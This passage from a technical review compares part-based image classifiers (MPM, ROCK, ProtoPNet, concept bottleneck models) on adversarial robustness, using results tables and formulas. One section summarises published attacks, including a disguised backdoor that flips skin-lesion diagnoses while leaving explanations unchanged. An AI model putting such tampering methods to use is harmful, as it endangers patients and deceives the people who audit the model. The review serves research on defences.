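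They also tried existing segmentation tools on the same kinds of pictures. SAM, a general segmentation model, drew good outlines where a part had a clear edge but did not name the parts. VLPart does name parts, but its names were roughly sensible only for the kinds of parts it had seen in training.

Mask R-CNN makes naming errors too, and a category filter corrects some of them. ImageNet gives the class of every training image, so the filter sets to zero the probability of any part that cannot belong to that class. Suppose the network gives a region in a picture of a cat a 40% probability of being "dog head", 35% for "cat head" and 5% for "cat body". The filter removes "dog head", so the label becomes "cat head". The filter cannot fix a bad outline or tell a cat's head from its body. On held-out images, it raised the average precision of the part labels, a score that rewards correct names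 and outlines, from 37.2 to 40.7 out of 100.

The filter works only because the class of each training image is known. A two-stage part model has to find the parts of a new image without being given its class, which is harder than producing pseudo-labels for training images.

### How MPM learns from the parts

The main network of MPM is an ordinary ResNet-50, which processes an image in a series of blocks, f_1 to f_l. A final layer, h_c, turns the features from the last block into class scores:

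F(x) = h_c( f_l( … f_1(x) ) )

During training, small side branches, g_i, predict a part map from the features of each of the last three blocks:

M_i = g_i( f_i( … f_1(x) ) )

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, these blocks produce grids of 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 cells. Li and colleagues shrink the part labels to fit each grid. An ear 16 pixels wide spans two cells of the finest grid but only half a cell of the coarsest, so the finest grid preserves more of its shape.

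The earlier blocks keep this detail but mostly detect simple patterns, which may not be enough to tell a dog's leg from a table's. Top-down connections therefore pass features from the later blocks back to the finer grids. In Li and colleagues' tests, MPM was most robust when it used all three grids and the top-down connections.

The side branches have only about 4.5 million parameters in total. A more powerful branch could work out the parts from features that represent them poorly, and the main network would learn little. Branches this small need features that already separate the parts, so training pushes the main network to provide them. Li and colleagues therefore describe the features as implicit representations of the part maps. This description fits the last block best, because the branches on the finer grids can get a part's identity from the later blocks, so the earlier blocks do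 not have to represent it.

As in Sitawarin and colleagues' model, the training loss is a weighted sum of the classification loss and the part loss:

L = L_cls + λ · L_seg

Here L_seg is the average of the part-labelling losses on the three grids, and λ is 1 in the ImageNet experiments. The part loss changes the blocks of the main network but not the final layer, which learns only from the class labels.

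Li and colleagues tested other values of λ on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose with λ, while adversarial accuracy hardly changed as long as λ was above zero. The gain in robustness therefore does not seem to depend on tuning λ carefully.

For adversarial training, Li and colleagues choose attacked images as Sitawarin and colleagues do, by searching for the permitted change that most increases the classification loss. They use only two steps of PGD, each of size 4/255, within a budget of 4/255. This is a crude search, but every extra step requires another pass through the network for each of 1.3 million images in each of the 80 training epochs.

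The network then has to predict both the correct class and the original part labels from the attacked image. The attack does not use the part loss. That makes sense for a model that will only output a class, but it means that the branches are never trained on attacks aimed at the part map.

After training, Li and colleagues remove the branches and keep only the blocks and the final layer. The finished model has the same size and speed as an ordinary ResNet-50.

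### What the pseudo-labels add

Li and colleagues trained MPM with three sets of part labels and tested each version on 10,000 ImageNet images with AutoAttack:

| Part labels in training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 4/255 | Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn only | 65.5% | 33.0% | 9.4% |
| Hand-drawn and unfiltered pseudo-labels | 67.8% | 38.8% | 13.1% |
| Hand-drawn and filtered pseudo-labels | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

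Training with only hand-drawn part labels lowered accuracy under attack by about five points. Without any part labels, the same network reached 67.1% clean accuracy and 38.1% adversarial accuracy at 4/255. Li and colleagues guess that the model overfitted to the images with part labels, learning their peculiarities instead of what parts look like in general.

The pseudo-labels turned this loss into a small gain, even though they contain no new human judgements about parts. They probably helped mainly by extending the part task to nearly every training image. They also come from a larger network than MPM, so MPM may have benefited from being trained to match its outputs.

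Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of the pseudo-labels also matters, but the evidence is weak. The filter clearly improved the labels, but it raised adversarial accuracy at 4/255 by only 0.3 points, or about 30 of the 10,000 test images, which could be due to chance.

### A classifier without a part map

MPM doesn't produce the part map that made two-stage part models readable. If it classifies a bird as a cat, a person can't see which region it mistook for a cat's head. They can only use the after-the-fact tools that work on any deep network, such as heat maps.

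One could still call MPM interpretable in a weaker sense, because training pushes its features to encode parts that people can name. But this does not show that the classifier uses the part information. The final layer can use any information in the last block's features, including textures unrelated to the part labels.

Keeping the side branches would restore a part map while adding only about 18% to the model's parameters, for a total of roughly 30 million, half the size of the two-stage model on ImageNet. As in Sitawarin and colleagues' Two-Headed variant, the map would not explain the decision, but it could serve as a warning when it disagreed with the predicted class.

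The quality of such maps is uncertain. Li and colleagues kept the branches small because they wanted to improve recognition rather than segmentation. The precision scores for part labels come from Mask R-CNN, a larger network built for segmentation, and the higher score also depended on knowing the correct class.

The warning could also fail under attack. The final layer and the branches use the same features, so an attack that makes those features more cat-like could change the class and the map together. Mao and colleagues' theory suggests that fooling both outputs is harder than fooling one, but Ghamizi and colleagues found no reliable protection under ℓ∞ attacks even when the attacker targeted all tasks at once. A fair test of the map as a warning would use attacks that aim for both a wrong class and a matching part map, which MPM's branches are not trained to resist.

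## Third view: a readable intermediate layer is not a defence in itself

Most of the evidence that a readable layer is no defence in itself comes from two types of model related to the part model. A prototype network compares patches of the image with patches stored from training, and a concept bottleneck model predicts named attributes, such as "curved beak", before it predicts the class. Both classify the image using an intermediate layer that a person can inspect, but neither produces a part map.

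These models can fail in three ways. An attack can change the predicted class, as with any classifier. It can also change the explanation but not the class, so that a correct answer comes with absurd reasons. Or someone can tamper with the model so that the explanation looks sound while the answer is wrong or rests on something else. The first two only require changing the image, but tampering requires access to the training data or the model's parameters.

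### How ProtoPNet decides

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, on which most later prototype networks build. ProtoPNet learns from class labels without part annotations. Its main test used CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the model had ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all.

A convolutional network first turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of several hundred feature values. A prototype is a list of the same length. The model measures the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 cells, then converts it into a similarity:

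s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + η) )

Here η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If η is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a similarity of 3.9, and a squared distance of 0.3 gives 1.5. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

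Each class's score is a weighted sum of all these similarities. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With only the two sparrow-head prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. Later training adjusts the weights.

Training pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the right class and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other classes. The model then replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest training patch from the same class. This step, called projection, makes the model readable because each prototype now corresponds to a piece of a real photograph. The explanation takes the form "this looks like that", pairing a patch of the new image with a patch from training.

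The model is trained without labels for parts such as the head, and it can locate a match only to one of 49 cells. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on such models and noted that a match doesn't reveal whether colour, shape or texture produced it. They list adversarial attacks among the open safety problems, a category for which none of the 53 papers offered a remedy.

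### Right class, wrong explanation

The first attacks on explanations of this type predate most of the literature on ProtoPNet. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) tested two earlier designs on handwritten digits. One, PrototypeDL, measures the distance from a whole digit to each of 15 prototype digits and calculates the class from all 15 distances. For an ordinary image, the nearest prototype almost always shows the correct digit.

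The attack moved the image away from the prototypes of the correct digit and towards those of other digits, with a penalty that discouraged any change of class. It could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the pixel range, or about 77/255, which is far more than researchers allow on photographs. In one example, an image of a 2 was initially 0.23 from a prototype "2". After the attack, that distance was 1.29 and the nearest prototype was a "0", at 0.94, but the model still classified the image as a 2. Across the test set, attacked images were about as close to the prototypes of some wrong digit as to those of the correct one.

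These models were designed to meet a stability requirement that the weights multiplying the interpretable features change little when the features change little. PrototypeDL's weights are constants, so it meets the requirement perfectly. But there was no such requirement on the features themselves, and the attack exploited this. ROCK has the same weakness, because its rules are fixed but its segmenter is an ordinary neural network.

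Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, attacked ProtoPNet itself, with a much smaller perturbation budget of 8/255. They took a correctly classified photograph of a bird and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as the head. They used 40 steps of PGD to lower the similarity there and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. The altered photographs looked unchanged and were still classified correctly, but the model now matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, often with a higher similarity than before.

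To measure how often this works, they took 200 correctly classified test images and tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. An image counted as a success for the attacker if any of the five moved, which is a generous criterion. They repeated the test on models that had gone through a fast form of adversarial training:

| Network inside ProtoPNet | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 | Explanation attack succeeds |
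|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3% | 15.8% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 79.6% | 0.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8% | 24.2% | 27.0% |

The zeros are the clearest evidence for the sceptical view. Without adversarial training, deciding from prototypes gave no protection against a ten-step PGD attack on the class. Adversarial training cut the success of the explanation attack by about two thirds, but lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points. Hoffmann and colleagues note that it wasn't obvious beforehand that this would help, because adversarial training is meant to protect the class, which had not been the problem in their experiment. Presumably it stabilised the features that both the class and the explanation depend on.

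A later experiment on birdsong recordings also supports this view. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) describes attacks that push a recording's features towards a randomly chosen prototype. The test score combined the stability of the classification with that of the internal features. For the ordinarily trained model, this score fell below 0.49 at attack budgets of 0.05 and above. With the better of two kinds of adversarial training, it was still 0.65 at a budget of 0.1.

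### Sound explanation, unsound model

An explanation can also mislead without any attack. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the CUB pictures of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEG files, then trained three ProtoPNets on the full dataset. Such a difference in compression could easily arise by accident if the pictures came from two sources. On test pictures compressed in the same way, the models were 80% to 82% accurate. On the original test pictures, which look almost the same to a person, accuracy fell to between 45% and 50%.

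The models had clearly learned to use the compression marks. Yet their explanations showed patches of birds matched to patches of similar birds, with nothing to suggest that compression mattered. Randomly compressing images from all species during training restored accuracy on the original pictures to 76–78% and made the similarities more stable, but did not completely remove the problem.

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that a prototype network can be made to display prototypes irrelevant to its task. They used ProtoViT, a more recent prototype network built on a vision transformer, and assumed an attacker with full access to the model and data. They trained ProtoViT on CUB, replaced every bird prototype with the most similar patch they could find in a collection of car photographs, then trained the model a little further.

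After the swap, the best of the three versions they tested still identified 85.7% of the birds correctly, down from 87.2%. The largest version's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6%, and the smallest's from 84.5% to 77.8%. But the explanations had become absurd. In one case, the strongest reason for calling a bird a least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4.

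Anyone would notice a headlight among bird prototypes, so this is more a demonstration than a practical attack. A subtler version used photographs of bird species outside CUB, and the best model again lost little accuracy, scoring 85.6%. The experiment shows that high accuracy is not evidence that the prototypes mean what they seem to mean. However, the attack depends on the projection step, which some prototype networks lack.

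One of these is PIP-Net, which Baniecki and Biecek attacked with a backdoor instead. A backdoor is a hidden rule, added during training, that changes the model's answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. They trained PIP-Net to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, then continued training on copies of the images with a small patch in one corner and the opposite label. With an ordinary backdoor, the explanation could highlight the patch, which might reveal the attack.

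To prevent that, they added a term to the training loss that kept the internal features of a picture with the trigger close to those of the same picture without it. The trigger then changed the predicted class but hardly changed the explanation, which they call a disguising attack. In a second version, the "red herring", they dropped that term, so the explanation could also change and show misleading evidence for the new class.

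On the most modern of the three networks tested, the disguising attack changed the diagnosis in 91.0% of the pictures with a trigger, while accuracy on ordinary pictures went from 87.6% to 87.5%. A hospital that checked only the model's accuracy and a sample of its explanations would have had no reason to suspect an attack. The attack was less successful on bone X-rays, where a smaller network lost 4.5 points of accuracy and changed its answer in 77.1% of cases.

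These results concern a different threat from small changes to pixels. Adversarial training does not protect against someone who controls the training, and a backdoored model might withstand every standard attack.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model replaces the unnamed prototypes with a fixed list of attributes chosen by people. It has two stages:

c = r(x), y = h(c)

The first stage, r, predicts how likely each concept is to be present in the image x. The second stage, h, is usually a linear layer that predicts the class y from a weighted sum of the concept scores. CUB is a popular dataset for this because it has labels for 312 attributes, such as beak shape and wing pattern. A person can correct a wrong concept prediction and see whether the predicted class changes.

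Baniecki and Biecek argue that such a model is better protected against tampering than a prototype network because it has no projection step in which to swap prototypes. A backdoor should also be easier to spot, because a person can compare "curved beak" with the beak in the picture. They didn't test this, and they expect that cleverer attacks could work.

Named concepts give an attacker of the class a clear plan. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026), the example is a hawk that a model takes for a crane because someone has shifted the concept "curved beak" towards "straight beak". When the second stage is linear, the smallest change that closes the gap between two classes has a simple formula:

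smallest change = (score of the true class − score of the target class) / ‖w_target − w_true‖

Each class has a vector w of concept weights. Suppose the hawk leads the crane by 1 point, and the crane's weights are larger by 3 on one concept and 4 on another. The difference between the two vectors has length 5, so a change of length 1/5 = 0.2 in the concept values is enough to erase the lead. The attacker raises the first concept by 0.12 and the second by 0.16, which adds 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1 to the crane's score relative to the hawk's.

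Sridhar trained a model on 15 CUB species with all 312 concepts. The average smallest change was 0.46, less than half of what it takes to turn one concept from fully absent to fully present. The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger smallest change. Its results depend on the weight of this term:

| Weight of the SPECTRA term | Clean accuracy | Smallest change needed |
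|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,249.6 |
| 1 | 46.0% | about 37 million |

Sridhar's abstract reports both the increase to "over 4,200" and a loss of only about two points of accuracy, but no single setting achieved both. The setting that kept accuracy at 70.2% reached 14.3.

The larger figures are doubtful in any case. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 values can differ by at most √312, or about 17.7. The model assigns different pictures to different species, so changing any picture's concept values by at most 17.7 must be enough to change its class. A smallest change of 4,249 is therefore impossible unless the reported number is scaled differently.

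A more basic difficulty is that an attacker changes pixels, and how far the concepts then move depends on the first stage. Sridhar's theory sets a limit, L, on how much the first stage can magnify a change. Moving the concepts by a distance D therefore takes an image change of at least D/L. SPECTRA's added term raises D but puts no limit on L. Sridhar gives examples of pixel attacks that changed the ordinary model's answer but not SPECTRA's, though adversarial accuracy at a fixed attack budget would have been a more convincing test.

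Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether a concept layer makes the predicted class easier or harder to attack. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that the concepts themselves were often unstable under attack, while Rasheed and colleagues (2024) reported that concept models kept more of their accuracy than end-to-end models under weak and moderate attacks. Both can be right, since the first study emphasised the stability of the concepts and the second emphasised the stability of the class.

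In their own experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept model built on the same network. They used an image generator to vary the pictures, either by adding noise to the generator's input or by switching attributes on and off. On CUB, the concept model's predictions changed more often at every strength they tried, but only one of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, a simpler set with ten classes and 18 attributes, both models were almost perfectly stable. These variations are not attacks within a pixel budget, so the results are weak evidence about robustness to PGD, but they do count against the idea that a concept layer automatically brings stability.

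### Margins and Lipschitz bounds

Defenders of readable models can reply that the problem lies in the network underneath and not in deciding by comparison. A simple prototype classifier can even come with a proof of robustness. It assigns an image to the class of the nearest prototype, and nothing else affects the decision. Let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The classifier's answer can't change within a radius of

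r = (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

If d⁺ is 2 and d⁻ is 5, the radius is 1.5. Moving the image by 1.5 can increase d⁺ to at most 3.5 and reduce d⁻ to no less than 3.5, so the correct prototype is never farther away than the wrong one. This holds for every possible change of that size, whatever attack produces it.

Distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so accurate prototype networks measure distances between features instead. A deep network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features, so the guarantee still holds for changes in the features but not for changes in the image.

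Khalid and Paaßen's April 2026 conference paper, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, uses a Lipschitz bound to extend a robustness guarantee from the features to the image. A network is L-Lipschitz around an image if it never magnifies a change to that image by more than a factor of L. If the prototype classifier's answer stays the same when the features move by at most r, the whole model's answer stays the same when the image changes by at most r/L, because such a change moves the features by at most L × r/L = r.

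With r = 1.5 and L = 3, the safe radius around the image would be 0.5. Reducing L does not always help, because a network that shrinks all distances also brings the prototypes closer together and reduces r. If L = 0, every image has the same features, so the classifier cannot tell them apart.

The radius is the Euclidean length of the whole change, not the largest change to any one pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255, the usual budget, gives a length of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74. A guarantee against all attacks within that budget therefore requires a radius of at least 1.74.

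To keep L small, Khalid and Paaßen add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if the features move too far. This takes much less computation than adversarial training. They tested it only against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, and judged the resulting robustness "still not satisfactory for interpretability".

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, extended the work later that year and added stronger attacks. They used three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which consists of ten easy ImageNet classes, shrunk here to 64 by 64 pixels. The results for the prototype classifier show both the cost in accuracy and how often the network broke the limit on L, which they set at 0.032:

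| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, Lipschitz training | Noisy pairs that broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 95% |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 55% |

The theorem applies only where the network respects the limit, so the trained models have no guarantee. Khan and colleagues say so, and call the robustness empirical instead of certified. Random noise is also a lenient check, because an attacker would look for the direction in which the network magnifies a change most. Enforcing the limit more strictly by increasing the weight of the penalty tenfold reduced violations on Imagenette to 13%, but clean accuracy in that series of tests fell from 66.5% to 30.7%.

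On MNIST, the Lipschitz-trained prototype model kept about 53% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.2 (51/255), while the models without Lipschitz training had fallen to almost zero. It was also the most accurate under PGD on CIFAR-10. However, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error succeeded there with changes of average length only 0.194. This was the same as for the prototype model without Lipschitz training, and about a ninth of the 1.74 needed to cover a budget of 8/255. On Imagenette, a classifier without prototypes did better under PGD than the Lipschitz-trained prototype model.

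Khan and colleagues also report a mistake in their preliminary experiments. They had included the Lipschitz penalty in the attacker's objective, where it partly counteracted the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

Some prototype classifiers have certified robustness. Khan and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Voráček and Hein that reached 80.3% clean and 40.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Voráček and Hein measured the size of a change by perceptual distance, an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, so these numbers are not comparable with results at 8/255.

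Margins can also help when the intermediate layer consists of named attributes. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied models in which a neural network recognises attributes and a second stage calculates class probabilities from them. They proved that, if the attributes are independent given the image, the class probabilities can't change by more than the attribute probabilities do. The second stage therefore adds no weakness of its own, and the model's robustness depends on the attribute network.

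The improved version tolerates a few wrong attributes, much as an error-correcting code tolerates a few wrong digits. A no-entry sign, for example, is red, round and has a slash. If an attack changes "red" to "blue", the combination fits no sign, and the model chooses the closest one. If any two classes differ in at least m attributes, the model can get up to (m − 1)/2 of them wrong, rounded down, and still match the right class. It can therefore correct two errors when m = 5 but none when m = 2. Traffic signs can be designed to differ in many attributes, but closely related birds often differ in only one or two.

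### What changes when people draw the parts

The intermediate layer of a prototype network has no correct answer to check against, because no one has marked which patch each prototype should match. Neither the training loss nor a test can therefore treat a head matched to a stomach as an error. A part map can be checked wherever a person has drawn the parts. Sitawarin and colleagues used such drawings in adversarial training, penalising every wrong part label on the attacked image. ProtoPNet's adversarial training had no equivalent penalty, so any stability in its explanations was a by-product.

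Training the intermediate layer on human labels doesn't protect it by itself. Concept bottleneck models are also trained on human labels, and Sinha and colleagues still found their concepts unstable. Labels on ordinary images don't determine how a network responds to attacked ones, and part models also collapse under attack without adversarial training. A readable layer therefore doesn't stop an attack on the class in part models either. Human-drawn parts do, however, give adversarial training a precise target.

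An attack could also change a part model's explanation without changing the predicted class. The Pixel variant uses only each class's total score, so an attack could swap the scores for "bird head" and "bird torso" everywhere and the model would still predict "bird". In ROCK, the swap would break the links between the body and the wings, tail and feet, so the bird's score would drop. A person would probably notice a bird with its head and torso swapped, but might not notice a similar error in an X-ray.

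Human-drawn parts help most against tampering. A part model has no equivalent of the attack that replaces prototypes with pieces of cars, because the meaning of each part label is fixed before training and anyone with a set of hand-drawn maps can check whether the model's output still matches it. Backdoors remain possible, and MPM and the Two-Headed variant would be the easiest targets because their class decision doesn't pass through a part map.

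A strict two-stage model is harder to tamper with unnoticed, but a trigger could still change the predicted class by shifting the scores behind the part map, without changing the label shown at any pixel. Passing only each pixel's highest-scoring label to the classifier would prevent this, but that step has no gradient, so the classification error could no longer train the segmenter.

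## How much robustness part models gain on part-labelled datasets

Training a part model requires images with labelled parts, and few datasets have them. Most of the older ones were made for segmentation or object detection, so each research group had to build its own classification test. These tests range in difficulty from distinguishing people from vehicles to classifying images into all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

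### What the datasets contain and what they cost

The table below shows Li and colleagues' comparison of PartImageNet++ with earlier part-labelled datasets. The last column adds the number of classes in the robustness tests that researchers built from each dataset. A part mask outlines one part in one picture.

| Dataset | Object categories | Part categories | Images | Part masks | Classes in robustness tests |
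|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes Panoptic Parts | 5 | 23 | 3,500 | 100,000 | 2 |
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 193 | 19,000 | 363,500 | 5 or 10 |
| PACO | 75 | 456 | 76,700 | 641,400 | none |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 24,000 | 112,000 | 11 or 125 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 3,308 | 100,000 | 406,400 | 1,000 |

PACO has the most masks, mainly on common tools, but the part models discussed here were not tested on it. Cityscapes images average almost 30 masks each, because streets hold many people and cars, while PartImageNet++ images average about four.

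PartImageNet takes all its categories from ImageNet, but 118 of the 158 are animals. It defines parts for 11 broad groups rather than for each category. Li and colleagues object that this can miss features specific to a category. For example, if every four-legged animal is labelled with a head, a body, feet and a tail, there is no label for a ram's horns.

For PartImageNet++, the group looked up the parts of each object in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A hammer, for example, has a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. Where Wikidata had no clear answer, volunteers named the parts that helped them recognise the object. Most classes had three to eight kinds of part, which together had to cover the whole object. One person drew the parts in all 100 pictures of a class to keep the labels consistent. Inspectors then checked ten of the pictures, and if two or more broke the rules, the whole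 class was redone.

Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours labelling parts in 91,000 new pictures, or about five minutes per picture. The dataset reuses PartImageNet's labels for 90 classes. At the same rate, labelling all 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures by hand would take about 114,000 hours, so MPM uses pseudo-labels for the pictures not labelled by hand.

### Two classes: people and vehicles

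Cityscapes consists of wide-angle photographs from a car's dashboard. Sitawarin and colleagues cut out each labelled person or vehicle as a square with a little padding and discarded objects smaller than 1,000 pixels. They merged pedestrians and riders into one class, "human", and cars, trucks and buses into another, "vehicle". This produced 29,728 pictures.

They used the same training schedule for all three of their datasets. Each model trained on unaltered pictures for 50 epochs (passes through the training set), then on attacked pictures for another 50, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. The figures below give clean accuracy followed by adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent:

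| Adversarial training | Model | Cityscapes, 2 classes | Pascal-Part, 5 classes | PartImageNet, 11 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 79.5 / 68.4 | 47.1 / 37.8 | 74.7 / 37.7 |
| PGD | Downsampled | 94.8 / 70.2 | 49.6 / 38.5 | 85.6 / 39.4 |
| PGD | Bounding-Box | 94.2 / 69.9 | 52.2 / 38.5 | 86.5 / 39.2 |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 96.7 / 52.5 | 80.2 / 12.6 | 90.6 / 7.7 |
| TRADES | Downsampled | 97.1 / 62.5 | 83.1 / 29.9 | 90.9 / 19.8 |
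| TRADES | Bounding-Box | 97.1 / 63.0 | 88.5 / 29.5 | 90.8 / 24.1 |

On Cityscapes, the Downsampled model was 15.3 points more accurate than the PGD-trained ResNet-50 on clean images, the largest clean gain in the table, and 1.8 points more accurate under attack. With TRADES, it gained ten points under attack and almost nothing on clean images.

The TRADES result is less impressive than it looks because the part models were compared with a very weak baseline. With two classes, the ResNet-50's 52.5% is hardly better than guessing. AutoAttack was also slightly weaker than usual, because the group ran three attacks instead of four after finding that one of its losses needs at least four classes.

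In the ROCK experiments, Li and colleagues built another two-class test, with 11,767 faces and 11,767 bodies. They considered it a toy test and left it out of most later experiments.

### Five or ten classes: Pascal-Part

Pascal-Part contains everyday photographs, usually with only a few objects. Sitawarin and colleagues labelled each picture by its largest object and kept the five most common classes: aeroplane, bird, car, cat and dog. They also merged fine-grained part labels, so that a dog's left front leg and right back leg both became "legs". The resulting dataset has only 3,662 pictures.

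The PGD results on this set are poor for every model. ResNet-50 classified fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly, even with only five classes. The part models gained 2.5 to 5.1 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points under attack. The set may have had too few images for adversarial training at 8/255.

The size of the gain also depended heavily on the settings. In a second comparison on Pascal-Part, the group reported 54.0% clean and 29.1% adversarial accuracy for ResNet-50, and 77.3% and 34.5% for a part model. The gain in clean accuracy was 23 points, compared with three to five in the headline table. The part models did better in both comparisons, but the Pascal-Part results don't establish by how much.

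Li and colleagues made a larger test from the same collection by cutting out single objects that overlapped little with others. It has 8,609 pictures in ten classes, with 37 kinds of part. With PGD training, ROCK had 71.5% clean and 26.8% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, against 72.5% and 25.4% for ResNet-50. At 4/255, ROCK's adversarial accuracy was half a percentage point lower than ResNet-50's.

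The gap widened with a stronger training method that adds two techniques to TRADES. The first, adversarial weight perturbation, shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training so that the network learns to tolerate such shifts too. The second averages the weights over many training steps. With this method, ROCK reached 31.7% at 8/255, compared with 26.3% for ResNet-50 and 28.8% for the much larger ResNeXt-101.

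### Eleven groups: PartImageNet made easier

PartImageNet's original split uses separate categories for training (109), validation (19) and testing (30), so a model would have to classify species it had never seen into broad groups such as four-legged animals. Sitawarin and colleagues wanted training and test images to come from the same distribution, as in CIFAR-10. They pooled all 24,095 images, split them again at random and had models predict only the broad group. Most species in the test images would then also appear in training, and mistaking one dog breed for another no longer counted as an error.

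On this test, the Downsampled part model seems to gain much more robustness with TRADES than with PGD training. Under attack, it scores 1.7 points higher than ResNet-50 with PGD training and 12.1 points higher with TRADES. Bounding-Box scores 16.4 points higher than ResNet-50 with TRADES.

Most of the difference comes from which accuracy the group matched. For the PGD comparison, they trained part models with nine different weights on the part loss and reported one whose adversarial accuracy was close to ResNet-50's, so the improvement appears in clean accuracy, which rose by 10.9 points. For TRADES, they picked models with about the same clean accuracy, so the improvement appears in adversarial accuracy.

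The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness also varies. Near 90% clean accuracy, a small loss of clean accuracy brings a large gain in robustness. When the group raised ResNet-50's β from 0.1 to 0.2, clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points and accuracy under attack rose by 10.5. Raising β from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 4.1. A model with slightly higher clean accuracy can therefore trade that lead for a large gain in robustness when β is low, but not when it is high.

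The group's full list of TRADES results contains several pairs of models with almost the same clean accuracy:

| Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 and Downsampled | ResNet-50 under attack | Downsampled under attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.6% and 90.9% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 12.1 |
| 88.7% and 88.7% | 18.2% | 33.0% | 14.8 |
| 85.4% and 85.3% | 27.5% | 37.2% | 9.7 |
| 83.4% and 83.4% | 31.2% | 38.0% | 6.8 |

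Sitawarin and colleagues write that their part models gain more than ten points under attack at any given clean accuracy. For Downsampled, that holds only in the upper half of this table.

The TRADES comparison may also favour the part models. Their version of the loss always uses attacked pictures to train the model on part labels, whatever the value of β. ResNet-50 has no part labels, so when β is small it learns almost entirely from unaltered pictures. At β = 0.05 it had 1.2% adversarial accuracy, while Downsampled had 19.8% and Bounding-Box 16.7%. Some of that lead may come from more adversarial training. ResNet-50 also generally did worse with TRADES than with PGD. At β = 2, its clean accuracy of 74.4% and adversarial accuracy of 30.5% were both below its PGD results.

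Part models hardly change the highest adversarial accuracy reached on this test. Across all settings, the best figure was 37.7% for ResNet-50 and 39.9% for the Downsampled part model. The choice of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made a bigger difference, moving the PGD-trained ResNet-50 between 32.0% and 37.7%.

The clearest benefit of part models is that they lose less clean accuracy when trained for robustness. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 had 92.9% clean accuracy and the Downsampled part model 95.2%, and AutoAttack at 8/255 reduced both models' accuracy to zero. PGD training then lowered clean accuracy by 18.2 points for ResNet-50 but only 9.6 for Downsampled. Nearly halving that loss matters a lot to someone who needs a robust classifier that still works well on ordinary pictures, even if the maximum robustness barely changes.

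### 125 classes: ROCK on PartImageNet

Li and colleagues kept PartImageNet's original categories, which makes the test much harder because the model has to tell similar animals apart. They dropped categories with fewer than 100 pictures and those whose part labels they considered unsuitable, leaving 20,509 pictures in 125 categories.

The results for the weakest and the strongest of their four training methods, under AutoAttack, were:

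| Training | Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 49.6% | 25.5% | 10.5% |
| PGD | ResNeXt-101 | 53.2% | 25.1% | 10.5% |
| PGD | ROCK | 51.6% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| TRADES with both additions | ResNet-50 | 52.6% | 26.6% | 11.5% |
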